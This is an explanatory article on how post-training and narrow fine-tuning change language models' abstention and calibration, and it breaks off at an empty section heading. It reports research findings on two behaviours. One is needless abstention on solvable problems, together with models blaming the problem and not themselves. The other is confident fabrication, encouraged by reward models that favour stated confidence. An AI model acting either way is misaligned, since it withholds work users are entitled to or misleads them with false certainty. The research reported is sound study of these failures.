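# Does narrow fine-tuning destroy a language model's willingness to abstain?

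## What does it mean for a model to abstain, and how is it measured?

A language model can respond to a factual question with an answer, right or wrong, or it can abstain by saying that it does not know, that the question leaves out a needed detail, or that the question rests on a mistake. The usual alternative to abstaining is hallucination, a fluent and confident statement that is false. Companies and researchers often use narrow fine-tuning, which trains a general-purpose model further on a single field or task, such as medical exam questions. Several groups have reported that the specialized model guesses where the original would have abstained. The measured size of that loss depends a good deal on what counts as abstaining and which metric is used.

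### The stages of training

A language model is first trained to predict text. The developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result is called a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that nothing in the text marks a statement as true or false, so the model learns regular patterns such as spelling very well but learns arbitrary facts, such as a particular person's birthday, poorly. For a base model, "I don't know" is only one of many plausible ways to continue a question.

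Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. The developer collects many kinds of prompts, pairs each with a desired response, and trains the model to reproduce those responses. Training on such pairs is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Next, people compare responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these judgements and then scores new responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the compared pairs, without a reward model.

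Some models are also trained to reason, usually through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its working and a final answer, typically to a mathematics or programming problem. A program checks the answer, and the model receives a reward if the answer is correct.

Narrow fine-tuning happens after all this, and often someone other than the model's developer does it. A bank or a research group might train the finished assistant on examples from one domain or task, most often by SFT. This training may update every parameter, or it may use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

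### Unknown questions and unanswerable ones

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, and adds that in practice it ranges from a flat "I don't know" to a hedge followed by a guess. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark, uses a broader definition that counts any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that answers part of the question and flags the rest. Both definitions share a core sense, which is declining to give a definite answer because the model lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer as put.

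Those two occasions differ. An unknown question has an answer that this particular model does not know. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its own researchers, and got three different dates, all wrong. An unanswerable question would defeat anyone. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. Other unanswerable questions carry a false premise, such as whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. (Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour, though Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found that the two overlap inside models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.)

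Many experiments test abstention with unanswerable questions, or with invented names that no model can have met, because researchers can label these questions once and use the labels for every model. Whether a question is unknown depends on the model and may change with fine-tuning. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and then, in the same words, who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. They classify the second question as beyond the model's knowledge, but strictly it is unanswerable because the book has no author. A model might learn to recognise odd titles while still making up answers about real but obscure ones, so a drop in abstention on one type of question is weak evidence about the other.

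Another language model now usually judges whether a reply counts as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues used a judge with 8 billion parameters, which was 88% accurate on a hand-labelled sample. The judge's instructions also affect which replies count. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) prints instructions that count a reply as an abstention if it points out the false premise and then answers a corrected version of the question. A search for the words "I don't know" would miss that reply. Abstention rates from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare, and small differences within one study are somewhat uncertain too.

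### How accuracy can rise while answers get worse

In a constructed example, a model is asked 100 questions, all of which have answers. It answers 70 and abstains on 30 before fine-tuning, then answers all 100 afterward.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 57 | 61 |
| Wrong answers | 13 | 39 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 0 |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 81% | 61% |
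| Right minus wrong | 44 | 22 |

Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, has risen by four points, but wrong answers have tripled. If the replies to the original 70 questions did not change, the model now gets 4 right and 26 wrong of the 30 questions it used to abstain on. A benchmark that counts only right answers would show only the four-point gain.

Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right, 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, so it ranks higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, which got 22% right, 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of a wide range of entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference description in 38.80% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30.00% and Gemma in 58.67%. The models abstained in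 the remaining cases, about 31% for Llama and under 3% for Gemma.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority grade answers as right or wrong and count an abstention as wrong. Under that rule, a guess never scores lower than an abstention. A team that picks its final fine-tuned model by accuracy on the target task therefore can't tell whether fine-tuning changed how often the model abstains.

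One remedy is to report errors separately. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) take the questions a model failed to get right and call the share it answered wrongly its hallucination rate. In the constructed case, that rate rises from 13 out of 43 (30%) to 39 out of 39 (100%). They also compute an index, which is right answers minus wrong ones as a percentage of all questions. Oddly, as they acknowledge, a model that abstained on every question would score 0 on this index and would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested.

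### Measures for tests with unanswerable questions

When a test mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, Wen and colleagues sort every reply into one of five cells, roughly as follows.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | A | B | C |
| Unanswerable question | (impossible) | D | E |

Most of the numbers in the literature are ratios of these cells.

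| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | E / (D + E) | share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains |
| Abstention precision | E / (C + E) | share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions |
| False-abstention rate | C / (A + B + C) | share of answerable questions on which the model abstains |
| Refusal-rate difference | recall minus false-abstention rate | how far abstention depends on the question |

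Not every paper uses these names as the table does. Wen and colleagues add B to the denominator of recall, so wrong answers to answerable questions lower the score. Suppose a model abstains on 40 of 50 unanswerable questions and gets 20 of 50 answerable ones wrong. Its recall is 80% by the table's formula and 57% by theirs. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark in Arctic science, uses the broader definition and warns that the two differ. Under that definition, a fine-tuned model's recall could fall because it gets more answerable questions wrong, even if it abstains just as often on unanswerable ones.

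The measured false-abstention rate is an upper limit on the true rate. A false abstention is one on a question the model could have answered correctly, but Cell C also includes abstentions on questions the model did not know the answer to, where abstaining was right.

Precision depends on the mix of questions. A model that abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones has a precision of 80% when there are equal numbers of each. If nine in ten questions are answerable, as may well be the case in ordinary use, the same behaviour gives a precision of 31%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) drops questions at random until the two classes are equal in size, which makes precision comparable between tests but of little use to a deployer for estimating how many needless refusals users will meet.

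Recall alone doesn't show whether a model abstains on the right questions. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because they found precision generally high, and Itai and colleagues point out that Kirichenko's benchmark therefore has no direct measure of false abstention. The refusal-rate difference accounts for false abstention by subtracting the refusal rate on answerable questions from the rate on unanswerable ones. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), base Llama-2 models refused under 8% of unanswerable questions, less than half a percentage point above their rate on answerable ones, so their refusals carried almost no information about whether a question was answerable.

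Prompt wording changes all these figures, even without any training. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) built a multiple-choice test in which every question includes the option "I don't know / none of the above" and half the questions have no other correct option. On the questions about Carnatic (South Indian classical) music, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 32.8% of the unanswerable questions under a neutral prompt and on 62.2% under a prompt that stressed the consequences of errors. Its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 48.0% to 38.4%. Any comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning therefore has to use the same prompt, or the difference may come from the prompt.

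### Why F1 needs a companion

Many papers fold precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a model refuses every question on a test with 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions. Its recall is 100% because it refuses every unanswerable question, and its precision is 50% because half its refusals are correct. Its F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%, which looks respectable even though the model is useless.

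This problem occurs in practice. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and then tried several methods of restoring its abstention. On FalseQA, a test built from false premises, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 56.51% and a difference of 23.34 points between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions. After a repair method called Rehearsal, F1 rose to 67.05% and the difference shrank to 2.28 points. If half the test questions are unanswerable, these figures imply that the fine-tuned model refused about 50% of the unanswerable questions and 26% of the answerable ones, while the repaired model refused about 99% and 97%. F1 rose by more than ten points even though the model had nearly stopped distinguishing between the two kinds of question, which is visible only in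 the refusal-rate difference.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broadly similar measure for unknown questions, which have no fixed label. Its Refusal Index is the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get that question wrong. In tests on 16 models, the index stayed stable when the overall refusal rate changed, as it should if it is to separate good judgement from caution.

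### Confidence

A model either abstains or it doesn't, but that choice usually reflects a degree of confidence. Researchers estimate this confidence by looking at the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens, asking it to state a percentage, or sampling several answers and checking how well they agree.

Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 points. To compute expected calibration error, the standard summary, researchers group answers into bands by confidence, take the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. If the same model gave another 100 answers at 60% confidence and got 60 right, that band would have no gap, and the calibration error over all 200 answers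 would be 10 points.

A model can be well calibrated and still be useless at deciding when to abstain. If it gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates the two. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Conversely, a model that gives 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones has poor calibration but an AUROC of 1. A deployer who knew this could make it abstain on only the wrong answers by setting the confidence cut-off between those two values.

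The accuracy–coverage curve shows how such a cut-off would affect accuracy. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. To plot the curve, researchers rank the answers by confidence and measure accuracy on the most confident portion as that portion grows. The constructed model above had 81% accuracy at 70% coverage before fine-tuning and 61% at full coverage afterwards. Both points could lie on a single curve. If the fine-tuned model is still least confident on the 30 questions it used to decline, then fine-tuning has shifted the cut-off without changing the ranking, and declining those 30 again would restore 81% accuracy on the other 70. If its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, the curve is flat, and declining 30 questions would leave accuracy on the other 70 at about 61%.

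### What "destroyed" could mean

At its simplest, the claim that fine-tuning destroys abstention might be about behaviour, meaning that the model now answers certain questions it used to decline. Abstention recall tests this, provided someone also checks the false-abstention rate. In the constructed example, the model stops abstaining altogether, but the counts alone cannot show whether anything else has changed.

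The claim might instead mean that the model's probabilities or stated percentages no longer track correctness. Testing this requires measuring both calibration error and AUROC. Rescaling can correct poor calibration, but if AUROC is near 0.5, no confidence cut-off will usefully separate correct answers from wrong ones.

The strongest reading concerns what happens inside the network. Shi and colleagues separate self-knowledge, a model's ability to tell what it knows from what it does not, from self-expression, its ability to act on that in its replies. Researchers look for self-knowledge directly by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a question is answerable from the network's internal activations on it. If probes work on the original model but fail on the fine-tuned one, that suggests the signal is gone, or at least no longer in a form that such a simple classifier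 can read. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

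## Do instruction tuning and RLHF make models less willing to abstain?

Narrow fine-tuning usually starts from a model already trained as an assistant, so the abstention it can remove comes mostly from that earlier training. Post-training, meaning instruction tuning and the stages after it, makes a model abstain more often than its base model on most kinds of question. It also tends to make the model more confident in its wrong answers, so how often a model abstains is a poor guide to its calibration, and vice versa.

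### What AbstentionBench tests

The most detailed evidence on behaviour comes from AbstentionBench. To build it, Kirichenko and colleagues searched for published datasets on abstention and uncertainty, reviewed a shortlist of 82, and kept those that had at least some questions calling for abstention. They then added mathematics and science problems. The benchmark has 20 datasets and over 35,000 unanswerable questions in six groups.

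| Group | Why a direct answer is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | An unsolved scientific problem |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | A question about leopards with wings |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | A question about current affairs |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person's viewpoint | A moral dilemma with no agreed solution |
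| Missing context | The background leaves out a necessary fact | A medical question without the patient's details |
| Unclear intent | The question itself leaves out what the user meant | A question that depends on the country but names none |

Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the missing-context questions by deleting text from existing problems. For example, the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K usually describe a situation and then ask for a number. The researchers kept the final question and removed everything before it. They also included the complete problems in the test to check whether a model still answers when it has the information it needs.

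Nearly all of these questions are unanswerable. Only the stale group resembles unknown questions, because stale questions have answers that this model had no chance to learn. The benchmark is therefore little evidence of whether a model abstains on obscure facts that were in its training text but that it didn't retain.

### What each training stage changes

Most companies release only the finished assistant, so it is hard to tell what each stage of training did. Tülu 3 is an exception. Its developers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and published a copy after each stage of training, first SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues ran the whole series through AbstentionBench at two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and also tested Meta's own assistants built from the same base models.

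| | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |
| Meta's own assistant | 70% | 66% | 74% | 64% |

The smaller base model's 44% looks high for a model never trained to decline questions, especially since base Llama-2 models refused under 8% of unanswerable questions in the 2023 experiment. The two tests used different questions, and AbstentionBench's broader definition of abstention probably explains some of the gap, because it may include a rambling continuation that mentions a doubt. This makes the 44% an uncertain baseline, though comparisons between one post-training stage and the next are less affected.

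The 8B model's average recall barely changed after SFT because a sharp fall on questions with missing context offset gains in most groups. The fall had a large effect on the average because these questions make up 12 of the 30 datasets and subsets in the benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the Tülu training data contained few prompts with missing context, so the model saw few examples of the right response to them.

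DPO then added ten points at both sizes, and RLVR removed two points at 8B and one at 70B. Kirichenko and colleagues treat the RLVR drops as a sign that rewarding checkable answers harms abstention. Drops this small are weak evidence by themselves, because they sampled the responses with some randomness and the judge misclassifies about one reply in eight. The much larger losses they found in dedicated reasoning models are stronger evidence.

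Part of the improvement may also reflect training on similar questions. The Tülu data included the training portion of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline, and seven of AbstentionBench's 30 datasets and subsets come from the same collection. This overlap weakens any claim that instruction tuning as such raises abstention, but it fits well with the narrower claim that a model learns to abstain on the kinds of question where its training examples demonstrate abstention.

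Results from Meta's assistants, which Meta trained with repeated rounds of SFT and DPO on its own data, support the same conclusion. The 8B version reached 66% recall, 15 points above the final Tülu model built on the same base. Size mattered much less than this difference in training. Meta's 70B and 405B assistants scored 64% and 68%, so recall varied by only four points over a fiftyfold increase in parameters.

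### Abstaining on questions the model can answer

A rise in recall is less useful if the model also starts declining questions it could answer. Kirichenko and colleagues saw some of this in Tülu, whose precision fell on stale questions. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for false abstention directly in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) 1,000 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion is true or false given some facts. Every problem had a definite answer. The models answered first with the options "True" and "False", then with "Unknown" added.

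With "Unknown" as an extra option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The rate ranged from 15.4% for Gemini on one set of problems to 69.4% for GPT-5.4-nano on the other. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it would pick "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. On ordinary four-option questions, the models chose an added "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time.

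How many of these abstentions were false in the strict sense? Ling and colleagues put the declined problems to the models again without the third option, and the models got about 66% right. Coin-flipping would give 50%. If the models truly solved a share $k$ of the problems and guessed on the rest, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.66$$

and $k$ is about 0.32. On that assumption roughly a third of the abstentions were on problems the models could solve, or about 11% of all the problems in the test. The models had got about 79% right across the full set, so the ones they declined were harder than average. They also chose "Unknown" far more often on a separate set of problems where it was the correct answer. Their abstentions carried real information, then, along with a good deal of needless caution.

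Ling and colleagues asked models whether the fault lay with the model's ability or with the problem. The models' answers attributed it to the problem in at least 94.6% of cases, so these explanations did not help tell the two apart.

Ling and colleagues did not test base versions of these three models, so the 34.5% figure does not measure the effect of instruction tuning. They did compare base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's open Gemma 4 models at four sizes. In the smaller models, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and the rate of "Unknown" answers. In the two largest, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, it still raised accuracy but made little difference to the rate of "Unknown" answers.

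They also examined Olmo-3-7B, an open model, with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the activations at earlier layers to give a rough estimate of its next-word prediction at each layer. Adding the third option raised the probability of "Unknown" mainly in the later layers. The rise was largest in the version with supervised instruction tuning, smaller in the base version, and smallest in a version trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone.

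Ling and colleagues suggest that this happens because training examples abstain in the same words, and give the same training signal, whether a question has no answer or is just hard. A small model may therefore learn when an abstention is plausible without learning when it is warranted. So when abstention drops after narrow fine-tuning, some of the lost abstentions may have been unwarranted.

### Refusal as a default

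Research on models' internals suggests that post-training builds abstention on signals the base model already has. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into a large number of directions, many of which correspond to a recognisable property of the text. Some of these directions indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, well enough to recall facts about it.

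*Do I Know This Entity?* tests whether these directions affect behaviour by steering, which means artificially strengthening them while the model runs. Steering could make the chat model refuse questions about known entities, or invent attributes for unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused. The autoencoders had learned these directions from the base model, before any chat training, so Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training repurposed a recognition mechanism that text prediction had already produced.

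According to the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku describes refusal as the model's default response, which features that respond to known entities suppress. The model therefore answers when a name is familiar and otherwise still refuses. On this account, many hallucinations happen because a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model lacks the fact in question.

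The same post reports an experiment in Arabic in which Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering the entity-recognition features still worked in the usual way, so the features evidently respond to how familiar a name is, whether or not the model has the associated fact right.

If this picture is correct, training could weaken abstention in at least two ways, by making the default refusal weaker or by making it easier to suppress. In either case, the model could still recognise what it knows. However, the evidence comes from only a couple of models and from questions about named entities, so it may not extend to questions with missing context. If someone asks for a dog's dose without giving its weight, the question contains no unfamiliar name, so a model would need some other signal to notice the problem. This may partly explain why Tülu's recall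 on such questions changed differently from the rest.

### Confidence before and after post-training

The evidence on calibration is less favourable. Early work used multiple-choice tests, where the probability a model gives to an answer letter can serve as its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied base models this way in 2022. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites their work among the evidence that such probabilities are often well calibrated and that calibration can improve as models grow. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that calibration was worse after post-training than before.

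Few developers have repeated the comparison in public. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration figures in the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of what outsiders know about the effect of post-training therefore comes from smaller open models.

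Nakkiran and colleagues studied the same issue in free-text answers. They asked a model each question 50 times, with some randomness, and used another language model to group answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 tests on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those under 1 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned versions were often overconfident.

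To separate the effects of SFT and DPO, one study compared Mistral-7B with a version of it after SFT and a further version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated. The base and SFT models were both better calibrated, which suggests that preference tuning causes most of the miscalibration.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured confidence differently, as the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of its most likely answer. They tested five base models and the assistants made from them on 22,267 factual questions, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model's confidence in it was at least 95%.

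| Model | Accuracy, base → assistant | Confident errors | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 9.7 → 37.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 4.2 → 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 1.8 → 26.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 1.7 → 26.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 6.6 → 37.1 |

Huang and colleagues stress the tenfold to 35-fold rise in confident errors. This somewhat overstates the change, because the assistants also gave far more correct answers with at least 95% confidence. A deployer who accepts only answers that meet that threshold cares about the share that are wrong. Calculated from the published counts, that share is 3% to 4% for the base models and 11% to 26% for the assistants, which is still a serious increase of about three to ten times.

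Raising the threshold further helps only a little. Of the answers Mistral's assistant gave with at least 95% confidence, 74.6% were right, and discarding the least confident fifth raised that to 77.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the same step raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%. Asking again doesn't help much either, since Mistral repeated the same wrong answer in 68.4% of resampled replies at an ordinary level of randomness.

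Part of the effect comes from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues removed it and gave the assistants the same plain prompts as the base models, confident errors fell, but in Mistral-7B, for example, they were still 13.7 times as common as in the base model. The counts for the same model and format vary between parts of the paper (Qwen3-8B's assistant has 1,768 confident errors in one comparison and 924 in another), so the direction of the result is more reliable than any particular multiple.

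The two studies disagree mildly about SFT. Huang and colleagues conclude that it already narrows the range of answers a model is likely to give, and that preference tuning then widens the leading answer's margin over the rest. After an adjustment for the extra conversational words in an assistant's replies, their SFT version of Mistral made 1,473 confident errors, about 10% more than the base model's 1,341. That increase is small compared with the difference between base models and finished assistants. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the SFT model remained better calibrated than the DPO model, which is compatible with a modest loss of calibration at the SFT stage.

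### Why text prediction produces calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues also propose a reason for this pattern, starting from the loss function. During pretraining, the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. Take a set of questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability $q$, and suppose that answer is right 60% of the time. Apart from a constant, the average loss is

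$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is 0.696 with $q = 0.7$ and 0.673, its minimum, with $q = 0.6$. So an overconfident model can reduce its loss just by lowering its confidence to match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

The rest of the argument is less secure because it assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn, which is plausible but only partly proved. It also requires the model to be able to estimate roughly, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer, since otherwise it could not adjust its confidence in the right places. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this requirement by training LoRA adapters to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Calibration was good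 where this prediction was easy. The prediction was hard for mathematics problems worked out step by step, and even base models were poorly calibrated on those, though they tended to be underconfident.

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to break calibration on the kind of data it trains on. Reinforcement learning works differently. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the one it favours is right 60% of the time. If it receives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is

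$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which keeps rising until $q$ reaches 1. The best policy is to give the favoured answer every time, and the model's probabilities then no longer reflect the 40% chance of being wrong.

DPO has a similar flaw. Its loss on a pair of responses depends on the margin, which is how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A larger margin always gives a lower loss, which falls from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. Huang and colleagues point out that the objective includes no test of whether the model has any factual basis for preferring one response so strongly. More training passes over the same pairs can increase the margin further.

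### Reward models that favour confident answers

RLHF can also distort the confidence a model states in words. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attached a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to responses from a standard test of reward models. When a reward model compared two copies of the same response, it tended to give a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the response was good or bad. A model trained against such a reward learns to state high confidence regardless of the quality of its answer.

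Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to rate their confidence on common-sense questions. The SFT models gave a range of scores, while the versions trained further with RLHF or DPO gave mostly high ones.

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but in their own figures for Llama3-8B, calibration error was lower after RLHF in nine of twelve comparisons. This seems to be because accuracy improved. On GSM8K with step-by-step working, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, and calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points. If stated confidence had always been 100%, the errors would have been almost the same, at 45.2 and 26.1 points. Stated confidence was close to the maximum both before and after RLHF, and it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was about 0.52 both times).

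They tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model on examples with attached scores, so that it prefers high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other keeps the reward model and corrects its output. It first scores the response with the confidence statement removed, giving $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average of recent scores, $\Delta$. The final reward is

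$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, claiming 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward and claiming 10% subtracts 0.8. For a response one point below average, the signs are reversed.

When Llama3-8B answered the common-sense questions directly, this correction cut calibration error from 17.3 points under ordinary RLHF to 4.6. AUROC barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.584, so the model was no better at identifying its wrong answers.

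### Restoring calibration afterwards

Huang and colleagues propose capping the margin in DPO, with a limit that depends on how uncertain the model is. In long training runs on Mistral-7B, this removed up to 35.3% (850) of the confident errors that standard DPO produced, which implies that about 1,560 remained, many times the number in the base model. Fixes applied after training, such as warning prompts or asking the model to check itself, removed at most 8.3% of confident errors when required to keep 97% of correct answers.

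Further SFT has done better than further reinforcement learning in some experiments. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning, on data from seven benchmarks. For the mathematics and trivia questions, the SFT data were the model's own correct answers. Calibration error was 3.4 points and AUROC was 0.879 after SFT, compared with 13.5 points and 0.809 after more reinforcement learning on the same data.

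*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning. The starting model gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%. SFT reduced calibration error to about 7 points on common-sense questions and 4 points on content moderation, and calibration also improved on data unlike the training set. Reinforcement learning left confidence almost unchanged but produced models about 3% more accurate on average. The models had to choose a single label, which is the easiest case for the loss-function argument, so the result may not hold for long answers.

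Reasoning models complicate the comparison because their confidence changes as they reason. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but its confidence afterward was more useful for picking out reliable answers than that of any other model tested.

Narrow fine-tuning, which is usually SFT on a single task, can improve an assistant's calibration while making it abstain less. If every training example ends in an answer, the model can learn accurate probabilities for those answers without being trained to decline. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 44% of AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions as a base model and on 66% after Meta's post-training. If a company then fine-tunes that assistant on its own data, the 22-point gain may persist or disappear, and a calibration score would not show which had happened.

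## How much abstention does narrow fine-tuning remove?

In controlled experiments, the effect of narrow fine-tuning has ranged from a complete loss of abstention to a large gain. The models that stopped abstaining entirely were trained only on answers, while the one that abstained more was also trained on examples of abstaining. These experiments used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger or newer ones.

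### Memorizing new facts

The most complete loss of abstention comes from an experiment in *SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned two assistants, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on facts neither model could have known. One training set, PISTOL, had 400 questions about 20 fictional contracts, and another, TOFU, had 4,000 questions about 200 fictional authors. The third covered news from January to June 2025, after both models' training data ended. Each model trained on one set at a time and learned to reproduce the answers almost perfectly.

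The researchers then asked 187 questions about invented things, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called "ftszeqohwq". Human judges counted a reply as an abstention only if it clearly admitted ignorance and referred to the question's subject.

| Training data | Llama, full fine-tuning | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, full fine-tuning | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISTOL (contracts) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.7% |
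| TOFU (authors) | 0% | 12.7% | 0% | 15.2% |
| News | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |

Shen and colleagues confirmed beforehand that both original models abstained on these questions, but they do not report a score. Models trained with their own fine-tuning method, which keeps the model close to the original, scored 95% to 100%, so the original models probably scored about as high.

The strict judging rule explains little of the loss. It would not have counted a bare "I don't know" as an abstention, but a looser check that searched the replies for common phrases of that kind also found no abstentions after full fine-tuning. After LoRA, it found at most 24%.

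The effect extended well beyond the subject of the fine-tuning data. Shen and colleagues asked Llama3-8B-Instruct whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the model's original training data ended before his death. The original model replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement and asked for more context. After full fine-tuning on the fictional contracts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy", and after LoRA fine-tuning it named Ringo Starr. This is an unknown question, whereas the percentages above come only from unanswerable ones.

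Another example concerns a contract that was not in the training set. The original model responded that it had no access to the document. The fully fine-tuned model gave the delivery address as 953 Aupudl Street, which looks much like the made-up addresses it had memorized.

LoRA preserved the most abstention after training on TOFU, even though that dataset is ten times the size of PISTOL. One possible reason, which Shen and colleagues did not test, is that TOFU's answers are full sentences, while PISTOL's are often just a name or a number, so training on TOFU changes the form of the model's replies less.

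### Learning a task

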